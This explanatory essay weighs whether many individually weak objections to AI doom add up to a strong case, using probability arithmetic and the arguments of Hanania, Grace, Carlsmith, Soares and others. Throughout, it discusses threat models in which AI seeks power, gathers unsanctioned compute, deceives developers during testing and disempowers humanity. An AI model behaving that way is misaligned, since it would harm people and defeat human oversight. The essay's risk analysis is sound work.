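# Is the Average Argument Against AI Doom a Fair Test of the Case?

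## What does it mean to judge the case against AI doom by its average argument?

AI doom is the claim that advanced artificial intelligence will probably kill humanity or permanently disempower it. A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to such an outcome. Critics call people who believe the claim "doomers" and have raised many objections to it, some careful and many not. The political commentator Richard Hanania, in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, finds the doomers' reasoning "somewhat compelling" but thinks they are wrong. He asks readers to judge the sceptics by "the totality of their arguments, not the average quality of each one". He writes that the case for doom fails if any one of the sceptics' objections holds, so they can have a good case even if each objection is doubtful on its own.

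Neither Hanania's page nor a translated copy, prog.world's *Horror stories about artificial intelligence as science fiction*, is dated. This makes at least one of his estimates harder to judge. He gave a 35% chance to AI research stagnating indefinitely, and any progress since he wrote counts against that guess.

### The basic case for AI doom

To judge an objection to AI doom, we need to know which argument it is answering, and doomers haven't made this easy. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay for the AI company Mechanize, complained that they had no standard argument to answer and no single text that unifies the AI safety community. Katja Grace (2022) gave one of the clearer outlines in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). She set out what she took to be the basic case, which has three steps,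 and then listed the gaps she saw in it.

1. **Goal-directed systems.** If people build superhuman AI, any given system is likely to be goal-directed, which roughly means that it picks its actions to bring about some outcome. Such systems are worth money, because an owner can hand over an objective and leave the strategy to the machine. Training may also produce them when nobody intended it. And there are "coherence arguments", which hold that a system with inconsistent preferences is under some pressure to tidy them up, so that a little goal-directedness may grow into a lot.

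2. **Goals that conflict with ours.** The outcomes these systems aim at will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to specify human goals for a machine, or how to give a powerful system any particular goal reliably. Some doomers add that human value is "fragile", so that a system with nearly the right values would still create a future worth almost nothing. Goals that are useful now and ruinous later, on the other hand, look easy to come by. Grace's example is an AI with the sole objective of maximising a company's revenue, which might serve the company well until it had enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society.

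3. **Enough capability to prevail.** If most goal-directed superhuman systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because those systems could take control of it. This might happen fast, through superhuman technology and scheming or through an "intelligence explosion", a cycle in which AI improves itself. It might also happen slowly, as AI systems gather more power and resources than people do.

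People new to the subject tend to find the second step odd, since most goals don't sound hostile. Grace explains the worry with two people, one who wants all things to be red and one who wants all things to be cubes. Their goals are compatible, because everything could be a red cube, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, they would compete for it. Similarly, a system that wants almost anything badly enough has a reason to control whatever would help it, including things people are using.

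This is a conjunctive case, meaning that every step has to hold. A sceptic who refutes one step has a sufficient objection, one that defeats the conclusion by itself if it is true. The first step also depends on somebody building superhuman AI. The computer scientist Cal Newport disputes this in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, where he denies that Anthropic and OpenAI can create superintelligent AI. To be sufficient, his claim would also have to cover everyone else who might try, for as long as they might keep trying.

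Many objections that sound sufficient undermine only one reason for a step without refuting the step itself. The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, says that predictions of runaway self-improvement lack anything like adequate scientific evidence. If he is right, and no such runaway ever happens, the fast version of the third step loses one of its supports, but the slow version is unaffected. His objection would then defeat a doomer's argument that relies on an intelligence explosion, but only weaken Grace's outline.

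Something similar is true of Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), which argues that stories of AI developing a will to survive and commandeering resources reveal more about people than about language models. This bears on the first step, because the stories are poor evidence that AI systems have drives of their own if people embellish them. Grace's economic reason still holds, since companies may pay for machines that pursue objectives whatever stories people tell about them.

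Other objections make a step less probable without refuting it. Grace makes several such objections herself. For instance, she points out that the pressures towards goal-directedness have some finite strength, that disaster requires some particular amount of goal-directedness, and that nobody has measured either.

### Three meanings of "average"

Hanania warns against judging the case by its average argument, but "average" could mean at least three things, and his defence of the sceptics is much stronger under one meaning than under the others.

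Judging the case by its average argument could mean taking the mean probability of a list of distinct objections. Hanania lists eight, with probabilities he says he made up. The lowest, at 10%, include the idea that AI will be benevolent because reason and morality go together. The highest, at 35%, are that research will stall and that people are fundamentally mistaken about what intelligence is. The mean of the eight is 22.5%, but Hanania combines them to get an 88% chance that the doomers are wrong.

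The mean is a strange way to grade a case, because adding two more objections at 10% each lowers it to 20% even though the sceptics still have every argument they had before. The mean also depends on how someone divides the arguments. Hanania admits that one can divide them however one wants, and he wonders whether his objection that AI won't seek power unless someone programs it to is just part of his objection that alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals we intend, will turn out to be easy. The blogger segyges, also a sceptic, thinks that merely having a lot of arguments is no merit. *Against doom and pause AI* therefore tries to include only arguments that overlap little and whose refutation would considerably strengthen the case for inevitable doom. Two sceptics with the same beliefs could thus publish lists with quite different means.

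"Average argument" could also mean the argument people hear most often, with each objection weighted by the size of its audience. A newspaper reader may never come across the idea that intelligence has diminishing returns, but may see some version of Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* every few weeks. That article names wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real threat. For such a reader, this argument is the case against doom, even if better objections exist elsewhere.

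Or it could mean the argument of the typical advocate, counting each sceptic once. This can easily differ from the argument people hear most. Suppose one sceptic in a hundred writes for a million readers and the other ninety-nine have a hundred readers each. The columnist's favourite objection then makes up about 99% of what audiences hear but represents 1% of the sceptics. The journalist Matthew Yglesias noticed a similar gap among people worried about AI. In *What the AI debate is really about* (2024), he wrote that, outside a handful of internet personalities, relatively few of the people who raise safety concerns about AI are saying that humanity is doomed. Sceptics are also hard to sort by label. Newport thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale but still expects harm from the pursuit of it, so "AI optimist" would describe him poorly.

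Hanania's defence, if it works, depends on there being several different objections, each with some chance of being right. Someone who has heard the same bad objection forty times has about as much reason to doubt AI doom as someone who has heard it once. So a person can agree with him entirely about the average argument and still think the public case against doom is as poor as it looks. The public case may also be a weak man, meaning a poor argument that some people really make and that is taken to represent a side with better ones.

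### What a bad average would count against

Even with the meaning fixed, a low grade for the average argument might be meant as evidence about whether doom is likely, whether the sceptics are reliable, or whether the policy they favour is sound. People often switch between these questions, and the answers can differ.

Unreliable reasoning can lead to a true conclusion. Suppose a walker picks a white mushroom and says it is safe to eat because all white mushrooms are safe. Some white mushrooms are deadly, but this one happens to be a field mushroom, so he is right. Nobody should trust him to choose mushrooms, though, because the same reasoning would lead him to call a deadly white one safe.

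*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes roughly the walker's argument. It lists the population bomb, peak oil and other predicted catastrophes that never came, then treats the AI question as closed: "The question is not whether they are right, since they are not". A list of predictions chosen because they failed can't support that much confidence, and the paper concedes in the same passage that nuclear war posed a real existential risk. AI may still turn out to be harmless. Raj Jha, who is on the worried side of the debate, grants this in *Is AI Optimism Just Hope and Handwaving?* He thinks the optimists might be right, though probably not because their logic was correct.

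The walker's reasoning is evidence about the walker, and bad arguments can likewise be evidence about the people who make them and the company they keep. The philosopher Joshua May, in *Why smart people make weak arguments*, describes how criticisms spread among critics of AI in general, who are a different group from the doom sceptics. People pick up views from their social circle, which May thinks is natural and probably rational, and in a polarised setting they gain status by expressing those views more forcefully. If doom sceptics work under similar pressures (May doesn't claim that they do), a run of weak objections would be a reason to trust them less on the subject, but it would be only slight evidence about what AI will do.

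Grading the average argument helps even less with policy, which depends on how good or bad the outcomes would be as well as how likely they are. Hanania puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 12%, and the chance that it does so *and* people could have done something about it at 4%. He thinks 4% is high enough that some people should work on the problem, but he applauds them only as long as they look for narrow technical fixes and don't lobby for government control. He expects AI to be a massive boon if it doesn't kill everyone, and he fears an indefinite delay of the kind he thinks befell nuclear power. Someone else could accept all his numbers and still want development stopped immediately, because they weigh the loss of AI's benefits against human extinction differently, and grading objections wouldn't settle that disagreement.

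The Scientific American article makes sense mainly as a claim about policy. Someone can think doom fairly likely and still want regulators to deal with wrongful arrests now. As an argument that doom is unlikely, the article looks weak, because the existence of one harm is no evidence against another. But it deserves an answer as an argument about what regulators should address first. Many objections to doom that seem bad may be reasonable answers to other questions.

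### Priors and likelihood ratios

We need three terms from probability to say how far a bad argument should change anyone's mind about doom. A probability here is a degree of confidence between 0 and 100%. A prior is the probability someone gives to a claim before considering a new observation. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the observation favours the claim. It is the probability of seeing that observation if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the observation is no evidence either way.

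In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a reader whose prior for doom is 10% learns that a laboratory has caught a new AI system gathering computing power that nobody gave it. The reader thinks there was a 60% chance of seeing this if doom is true and a 40% chance if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5. Out of 100 possible worlds that match the reader's prior, 10 are heading for doom and 90 are not. The laboratory makes its discovery in 6 of the 10 and 36 of the 90, or 42 worlds in total. Six of those 42 are heading for doom, so the reader's new probability is 6/42, or about 14%.

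A second reader with a prior of 1% who agrees about the 60% and the 40% will end up at about 1.5%. Neither reader has made a mistake, even though they gave the same evidence the same weight and still disagree almost as much as before.

Much of the dispute over AI doom is about priors, though people treat it as a dispute about arguments. Hanania says that the side with the elaborate story has the burden of proof, and that we can dismiss most science fiction as forecasting without knowing exactly where each story goes wrong. In effect, he is telling readers to start with a low prior. *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* also starts from "a very low prior", then classifies every argument for doom its author knows of as either bad or weak. A doomer whose prior is 50% could agree with much of that sorting and still be worried.

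In the average-argument test, the observation is a poor objection rather than a laboratory result. The likelihood ratio depends on how much more often sceptics would make poor objections if doom were true than if it were false.

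## Can many weak objections add up to a strong case?

Hanania thinks many weak objections can add up to a strong case. Suppose there are ten objections to AI doom, each with only a 20% chance of being true. The doomers are right only if all ten are false. The chance of that is 0.8^10, or about 11%, which leaves an 89% chance that at least one objection is true. Someone who considered the objections one at a time would find each of them unconvincing, but would still probably be wrong to believe in doom.

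The method also works when the probabilities differ. The result is 1 minus the product of each objection's chance of being false.

### From eight objections to 4%

Hanania then tries this on eight real objections, assigning each the probability shown below. The right-hand column is the chance of doom that remains as we multiply in each objection, starting from 100%.

| Objection | Probability | Chance of doom left |
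|---|---|---|
| Intelligence has massive diminishing returns, so a smarter AI won't have much of an advantage | 25% | 75% |
| Alignment turns out to be relatively trivial | 30% | 53% |
| AI won't seek power unless someone programs it to | 25% | 39% |
| AI will be benevolent, because reason and morality go together | 10% | 35% |
| AI will find it useful to negotiate with people and keep them around | 10% | 32% |
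| AIs will check and balance one another | 10% | 29% |
| AI research stagnates indefinitely | 35% | 19% |
| Intelligence is really a collection of separate abilities, and we've misunderstood it | 35% | 12% |

Together, the eight objections on the list give an 88% chance that the doomers are wrong, even though their average probability is 22.5% and none is more likely than not to be true.

Hanania then asks how much of the remaining 12% anyone could do something about. He puts the chance that nothing can be done at 40%, and the chance that politics would block a solution, if one exists, at another 40%. Multiplying 0.12 by 0.6 twice gives about 4%, which is the chance of a doom that people could prevent. His p(doom) is still 12%, because the last two steps don't make humanity any safer. In nearly two thirds of those cases, people die or lose control with no way to prevent it.

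The first 40% is also odd, because it has to apply only to worlds where all eight objections have failed. Alignment is not trivial in any of those worlds, so the chance that it is impossible should be higher there than we would estimate without assuming that the objections fail.

Hanania acknowledges that his probabilities are arbitrary. Even with better numbers, the calculation would work only if each objection were sufficient on its own and the objections were independent, meaning that learning one is false doesn't change the probability of the others. Hanania briefly discusses overlap between his objections, but he asserts without argument that any one of them would be enough.

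### Would one true objection be enough?

One objection is that superhuman AIs will check and balance one another. Hanania writes that this "can create dangers for humanity, but opportunities for it to thrive". An opportunity to thrive doesn't guarantee survival, so the objection as he states it could be true and doom could still happen.

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), gives a more careful version of his approach. It describes four ways in which humanity could survive AI. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals might keep it from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy us. Any one of these stories is enough for humanity to survive, because survival is part of how the paper defines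 each one. When we estimate a story's probability, we therefore have to include the chance that the barrier, ban, goals or safeguards would actually save us.

Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, replied that their four stories leave little room for AIs that check one another. He gave that idea a much stronger form than Hanania does. He imagines many superhuman AIs, some or all misaligned and some entirely outside human control. If one tried to take over, others might stop it. Dung compares this to human society, where no individual has caused an existential catastrophe because none is capable of it and large groups that might want one find it hard to coordinate.

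In their answer to critics, Cappelen and colleagues were happy to add this as a fifth story, and they offered a simple model of when it would work. Suppose, for illustration, that any given superintelligent AI has a 40% chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 40% chance of surviving. If there are many, about 40% of them will be aligned, and if the AIs bargain rather than fight, the aligned ones will end up with roughly 40% of the resources. Humanity will then survive with a smaller share of the future. Most people would prefer a guaranteed 40% share to a 40% chance of getting everything.

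But Cappelen and colleagues explain how the model could fail. The AIs might fight. Misaligned AIs might be able to destroy humanity easily even with aligned ones around. Or aligned AIs might be less capable than the others (an "alignment tax") and so bargain from a weaker position. They conclude that it is hard to say whether many superintelligent AIs would be safer for us than one.

The model also works only if some of the AIs are on our side, and in the worst case that Dung allows, none of them are. A balance of power might then stop any one AI from ruling the others, but it's unclear why it would protect people, who aren't one of the powers. The AIs could crowd us out without coordinating, just as rival companies can price people out of a city. So this objection must also assume that some of the powerful AIs care what happens to humans, and Hanania's 10% doesn't obviously include that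 assumption.

Several of his other objections have the same trouble.

- **Diminishing returns.** An AI may not need much of an advantage. *What if superintelligence is just weak* argues that an AI could be dangerous without any miraculous feats of reasoning, since nobody has to derive relativity from first principles to engineer a bioweapon. Cappelen and colleagues think that AI of roughly human intelligence could already threaten humanity's existence.
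- **Separate abilities.** Perhaps no single quantity called intelligence exists for an AI to have more of. But a system that was superhuman at hacking, persuasion and weapons design, and mediocre at everything else, would still be a problem.
- **Trivial alignment.** This would deal with AIs that have the wrong goals by accident. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that an AI could be perfectly aligned with someone evil. He also worries about people gradually losing power to AI, or giving up their humanity to keep pace with it.
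- **Programmed power-seeking.** If AI seeks power only when someone programs it to, then we are safe only as long as nobody does.
- **Negotiation.** An AI that keeps us around because we're useful hasn't killed us, but it may have permanently disempowered us, and that counts as doom too.

The two remaining objections do better. If some law ties reason to morality, so that every sufficiently capable AI is benevolent, then even a dictator's AI would refuse its orders. Hanania's evidence, that smarter humans and societies tend to be more ethical, would only support a tendency with exceptions. And if research stalls before AI becomes dangerous and never resumes, there is no doom.

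Hanania does say at the start that he is answering people who think AI will kill us because its goals are misaligned with human values. If alignment were trivial, that would be enough to answer this narrower claim. But he later describes his 12% as the chance that "humanity ends", which could happen in other ways.

Even a true objection may not be enough to prevent doom. To estimate roughly how much this matters, suppose each of the eight objections, if true, has only a 50% chance of averting doom. That halves each objection's contribution, so the 30% for alignment becomes 15%, and the remaining chance of doom rises from 12% to 38%. We could avoid this reduction by rewriting the objections so that each would be sufficient if true, for instance by claiming that greater intelligence brings no dangerous advantage, but those stronger claims deserve lower probabilities.

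The ban that Cappelen and colleagues include among their survival stories raises the opposite problem. A lasting worldwide ban would avert doom, and under Hanania's method it would count as a way for the doomers to be wrong, even though some doomers are asking for one. Harms objects to people who say their p(doom) is low because humanity might stop building AI, since he is predicting what happens if it doesn't stop. So a high chance that doom never happens doesn't imply a high chance that the doomers' reasoning is wrong.

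### Objections that stand or fall together

Now suppose that all eight objections are sufficient after all. How much they add up to still depends on how they are related.

Hanania's numbers imply that research stagnates in 35 of 100 equally likely futures. If the other seven objections are true only in futures where research also stagnates, they add nothing to those 35. At the other extreme, the objections might be true in different futures. The eight probabilities sum to 180%, enough to cover all 100 futures. So without assuming independence, we can conclude from these numbers only that the chance of at least one objection being true is between 35% and 100%, and that the chance of doom is between zero and 65%.

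Dependence between objections sometimes helps the sceptics. If AI research stagnates before anyone builds a superhuman AI, there will be no superhuman AIs to check and balance one another, so those two objections can't both be true. The chance that one of them is true is therefore the sum of their separate chances, 45%, whereas Hanania's method gives 41.5%. But most of the obvious connections on his list hurt the sceptics' case. Besides the overlap between programmed power-seeking and trivial alignment, he notes that diminishing returns is "conceptually pretty close" to the idea that we've misunderstood intelligence.

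Merging the objections that overlap doubles the remaining chance of doom. We can combine diminishing returns with the mistake about intelligence, at the higher of their two values, 35%. We can also combine trivial alignment, programmed power-seeking and natural benevolence, at 30%, since all three are ways for AI to end up with goals we can accept. That leaves five objections, at 35%, 30%, 10%, 10% and 35%. Multiplying the chances that they're false (0.65 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.65) gives a 24% chance of doom.

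This slightly understates the sceptics' case, because it treats the weaker objections in each group as adding nothing. If the merged groups are independent, and the objections within each group overlap at least somewhat, the right figure is between 12% and 24%.

Merging objections works when they visibly overlap. It's harder to deal with objections that look different but share an assumption. For example, sceptics might separately argue that engineers will fix misaligned systems, that regulators will step in, and that the public will refuse to use dangerous products. All three arguments depend on people noticing that something is wrong while there is still time to act.

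Suppose the ten objections from earlier, at 20% each, all need an assumption like this, which has a 50% chance of being true. If the assumption is true, each objection has a 40% chance of being true, independently of the others. If it's false, all ten fail. Each objection still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one is true is now half of 1 − 0.6^10, or about 50%, compared with Hanania's 89%. An eleventh objection of the same kind would barely raise that chance, and even a thousand couldn't raise it above 50%.

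A sceptic working through these objections in order should also lose confidence in the remaining ones as each one fails. If the first three turn out to be false, the shared assumption is more likely to be false too, and the chance that the fourth is true drops from 20% to about 7%. Hanania's method would leave it at 20%.

To account for dependence between objections, we can make each probability conditional on the failure of the objections before it, as Cappelen and colleagues do with their survival stories. They estimate the chance that the first story fails, then the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on, and multiply the results. Done properly, this doesn't require assuming independence. With Hanania's list, if alignment has turned out to be hard, we might lower the probability that AI seeks power only if programmed to from 25% to 10%. If intelligence has turned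 out to bring a large advantage, we might also lower the probability that we've misunderstood intelligence from 35% to 20%. Those two changes (again with invented numbers) raise the chance of doom from 12% to 18%.

Doing it properly is difficult, and people can believe they have when they haven't. Harms was responding to Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger who listed five things that could block doom:

1. We never build superintelligent agents (10%).
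2. Ordinary training on human feedback makes AI safe enough by default (70%).
3. If it doesn't, better alignment methods work (70%).
4. If those fail too, AIs have alarming near-misses and people shut them down (60%).
5. If that doesn't happen, the AIs turn out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%).

The remaining chance of doom is 2.6%. The blogger said that each number assumed the earlier blocks had failed. Harms replied that saying so isn't enough, because one has to revise one's estimates enough at each stage. The blogger gave both ordinary training and the next method a 70% chance of working. But if ordinary training has failed to make AI safe, alignment is harder than the blogger expected, and it's strange to be just as hopeful about the next method. Lowering only the second 70% to 40% would double the chance of doom to 5.2%.

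Cappelen and colleagues find this arithmetic more worrying than Hanania does. They argue that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident in the survival stories to rule out any significant risk. Suppose each of their four stories has an even chance of coming true if the ones before it fail. The probability of doom is then 1 in 16, or about 6%. For that to fall to 1%, each story would need a chance of about 68%. Hanania's 88% sounds reassuring mostly because he compares it with the view that doom is more likely than not.

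### Splitting an objection into many

Hanania knows that his list could be divided differently. He thinks there are more ways to split arguments than to combine them, and that the case for doom "would look worse" if he had listed every way of solving alignment with a probability for each.

Splitting an objection into several shouldn't by itself strengthen the case against doom. If Hanania believes there's a 30% chance that alignment is trivial, the total should stay at 30% when he splits that claim into six ways it could be trivial. If the six ways are equally likely and independent, each needs a probability of about 5.8%. But hardly anyone estimates probabilities that precisely, and a person asked about each way separately might well say 10%, which sounds modest. The total for trivial alignment would then rise to 47%, and Hanania's chance of doom would fall from 12% to 9%, without any new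 evidence about AI. Twenty ways at 5% each would raise the total to 64% and lower the chance of doom to 6%.

Some critics call this a reverse multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists many ways an outcome could come about, slightly overestimates the probability of each, and concludes that the outcome is nearly certain. It mirrors the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone makes an outcome look improbable by splitting it into many steps that must all happen. Harms gives an example that goes against the sceptics. To survive superintelligence for a hundred years, humanity has to survive it in each of those years. Someone who knows nothing about the year 2093 might think a 99% chance of surviving that year is reasonable. Using the same figure for every year gives a 63% chance that AI kills everyone within the century.

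Splitting can sometimes be informative, because a person who lists ways of solving alignment may remember some they had overlooked, in which case 30% was too low. But Hanania predicts the result before making the list. He should raise the 30% now if he expects an honest list to bring him above it, and ignore the list if he doesn't expect it to be honest. Listing only the ways alignment could succeed is also one-sided, since an equally long list of ways it could fail might make 30% look too high.

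One defence is to include only arguments that barely overlap, which stops people from counting the same consideration twice. Some inflation can remain, because the twenty ways of solving alignment could be completely separate and still each be given a probability that is a little too high.

### How much the made-up numbers matter

It would be unfair to dismiss Hanania's probabilities just because he made them up, since everyone in this debate does something similar. *The AI Risk Spectrum (2025)* says there is no standard method for calculating p(doom), and that each estimate reflects a person's own judgement about things like timelines and the difficulty of alignment. Hanania also avoids very low numbers because smart people disagree strongly about nearly all of these questions.

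But his method magnifies small errors. If each of the ten objections has a 20% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 89%. At 10% each it is 65%, and at 5% each it is only 40%. The verdict on doom therefore depends on whether an odd claim about machine benevolence deserves 5% or 20%, which few people can tell by introspection.

These errors may not cancel out, because the same person is judging every objection, and someone who overrates one is likely to overrate the others. This creates the same problem as a shared assumption. Suppose Hanania gives each objection a 20% chance, but the right figure is equally likely to be 10% for all of them or 30% for all of them. The average for each objection is still 20%, but the combined chance falls from 89% to 81%.

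A more basic worry is that Hanania chose views that "don't sound crazy" to him and gave each at least a 10% chance. Anyone who follows that rule will be at least 90% sure that any claim is false after hearing twenty-two independent objections to it. Most interesting claims have attracted at least twenty-two objections that don't sound crazy. So a high total shouldn't persuade us unless we have some reason to think that each objection deserves its 10%.

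### What survives of the defence

One part of Hanania's argument doesn't require the objections to be independent or carefully separated. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* states that if any one of several conditions would cause a disaster, the disaster is at least as probable as each of those conditions. By the same rule, if any one of the objections would be enough to rule out doom, the chance of avoiding doom is at least as high as the chance that the strongest objection is correct.

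A case of this kind is at least as strong as its strongest objection, which is at least as strong as the average one. The average therefore understates the case unless the objections are all equally probable and are true in exactly the same circumstances, in which case they amount to a single objection and the average is accurate. On Hanania's numbers the average is 22.5%, but the sceptics have at least a 35% chance of being right.

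If one of Hanania's strongest objections is sufficient and has a 35% chance of being right, the chance of doom is at most 65%. Anyone who accepts this can't also be nearly certain that AI will kill everyone. But at 65%, doom is still probable, so to defeat the case for it, sceptics also need the objections to be somewhat independent of each other, though not very. If the objections about stagnating research and the mistake about intelligence were both sufficient, fully independent and 35% likely to be right, they would lower the chance of doom to 42%, even without the other six.

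The 12% chance that all eight objections fail may also overstate the chance of doom. Even if they all fail, something Hanania hasn't thought of might save us, and he says he's sure there are other arguments that would lower the number. Dung makes this point about survival stories in general. Any list of them may be incomplete, so the chance that they all fail is an upper bound on the chance of doom.

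Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that it matters much. They compare the task to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. You list the obvious reasons he might not, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter, and if he stays at home it will very likely be for a reason on your list. The comparison seems too reassuring, because we know why people skip parties from watching them do it many times, and nobody has watched a civilisation build superintelligence. Hanania's 12% also works as an upper bound only if his objections are sufficient, and most of them, as he words them, are not.

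Dung suggests also estimating the probability of doom from the arguments for it. Each argument describes one route to disaster, and since there may be others, the probability of the routes we know about gives a lower bound. If that lower bound is higher than the upper bound from the survival stories, at least one of the two estimates is wrong.

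## Does the case for AI doom pass the same test?

A reader commenting under Hanania's essay pointed out that his arithmetic can also be used to argue for doom. There are many ways AI could kill us, and any one of them would be enough. If there are ten, each with a 20% chance of happening, Hanania's method gives an 89% chance that the doomers are right, the same figure he got for their being wrong.

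These two figures can't both be correct, because a sufficient objection, if true, rules out every route to doom. The chance that some objection is true and the chance that some route leads to disaster can therefore add up to at most 100%, but here they add up to 178%. Anyone who finds both lists plausible has overrated the items on at least one of them or missed how much the items overlap, but can't tell which from the arithmetic alone.

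### Which side needs everything to go right?

We can word any forecast about doom as a conjunctive case or a disjunctive one, because if either doom or survival needs three things to happen, the other needs only one of them not to. So the real disagreement is over what happens by default. Hanania thinks the arrival of AI is like crossing a desert, where a motorist dies of thirst only if the car breaks down, the phone has no signal and nobody drives past. Many doomers think it's like launching a rocket, which reaches orbit only if the engines, the guidance system and the fuel tanks all work.

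Nate Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, argued that humanity will survive only if several things all go right. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) Soares, a colleague of Harms at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. People kept asking him how he could be so confident that humanity would hit such a small target, and he answered that survival is the small target. For humanity to survive, he argued, someone has to find a way of using AGI that stops the world from being destroyed, researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, and the organisations involved have to function well enough to use the solution.

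Soares expected people to complain that he was multiplying several lowish probabilities as if the requirements were unrelated. He agrees that they're correlated, mostly because they all depend on how competent humanity is. He takes the American government's response to COVID as a sign that humanity isn't very competent. But he accepts that, because of the correlation, adding more requirements can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he has misjudged humanity's competence.

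Correlation between the requirements for survival can matter a lot. Suppose humanity must meet three requirements, and there's a 25% chance that it is competent. If it is, it has a 90% chance of meeting each one. Otherwise it has a 20% chance. Overall, each requirement then has a 37.5% chance of being met. Treating them as independent gives a 5% chance of survival, but the right answer is 19%.

Some of Soares's requirements may not be necessary, just as some of Hanania's objections may not be sufficient. Soares admits that good enough technical solutions might make up for poor coordination, and that humanity might avoid the alignment problem altogether, for instance by first learning to emulate human brains on computers.

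A conjunctive case can also have disjunctive steps. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform people. It lists advantages such as speed and mathematical ability, any one of which would be enough. If there were five such advantages, independent of each other and each with a 30% chance of being enough, the claim would be 83% likely. But if doom also requires these systems to have bad goals, and the chance of that is 20%, then the chance of doom is at most 20%, however many advantages we list.

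An argument that needs all of its steps to be true is never more probable than its least probable step, so judging it by the average strength of those steps is too lenient. The same test was too harsh on the sceptics because they need only one of their claims to be true.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, gave a probability to each of the six premises in his conjunctive case. The premises are about what will happen by 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they would gain from having power over people.

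| Premise | Probability | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It's much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
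| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The average premise in Carlsmith's case for AI doom has a 64% chance of being true, but the conclusion has only a 5% chance. Someone who graded the case by its average premise would think doom more likely than not.

Carlsmith's two lowest numbers reflect his hopes about testing and correction. He expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before anyone deploys a system, unless the system deceives its developers. He also notes that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the end of human control, and that people might start addressing the problem after a disaster of that size.

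He didn't put much weight on the total. His low-end and high-end estimates for the premises gave a range of about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. The 5% is a lower bound, since power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of the premises were false, and he left out disasters in which AI gives power to the wrong people. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

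In an appendix, Carlsmith compressed the argument into three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and still got about 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave the same three premises probabilities of about 85%, 95% and 95%, which make doom about 77% likely. That is about fifteen times Carlsmith's result from the same conjunctive argument. So pointing out that the case for doom has several steps isn't enough to dismiss it unless at least one of the steps is doubtful.

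### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares suspected that even 77% was too low, partly because he hadn't properly corrected for the multiple-stage fallacy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, his co-author on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, named the fallacy. The Arbital wiki entry *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, because Trump had to pass six stages and had at best a 50% chance of passing each.

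By late March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's reasoning implied that he had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 75%. A low forecast in August may have been reasonable, since the nomination surprised many people. The mistake was to assume that, after passing four stages, Trump still had no better than an even chance of passing the fifth.

Yudkowsky divides the fallacy into three errors.

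1. People update too little from one stage to the next, because it's hard to imagine how differently we would see the world if all the earlier stages had happened.
2. People forget other routes to the same outcome. Trump won enough delegates in Silver's fifth stage, so the convention fight that was supposed to be the sixth never took place.
3. People prefer middling probabilities. Someone who is reluctant to go above 80% for any stage can't give more than an 11% chance to an outcome with ten stages.

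Hanania could be making the same errors, because his calculation is a multiple-stage estimate too, with the failures of his objections as the stages.

Yudkowsky advises people not to use this method at all, which goes too far, because multiplying is valid as long as each probability takes the earlier stages into account. If the answer is wrong, someone has treated an optional stage as required or given a stage the wrong probability. Carlsmith warns that forecasting the conclusion directly can hide how many things it depends on.

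*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) argues that the failure to update is the most important of the three errors. It converts the probabilities that Carlsmith's reviewers gave his six stages to log-odds, then checks whether reviewers who gave a high number to one stage also tended to give high numbers to others. Of the 15 pairs of stages, 13 were positively correlated. If each correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least 13 positive ones would be 0.4%.

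The author then tells readers to put almost no trust in this result. The 15 correlations aren't independent, and the author wonders whether the post would have included them if they had pointed the other way. The analysis also leaves out one anonymous reviewer and uses a formula to spread Soares's three probabilities across six stages.

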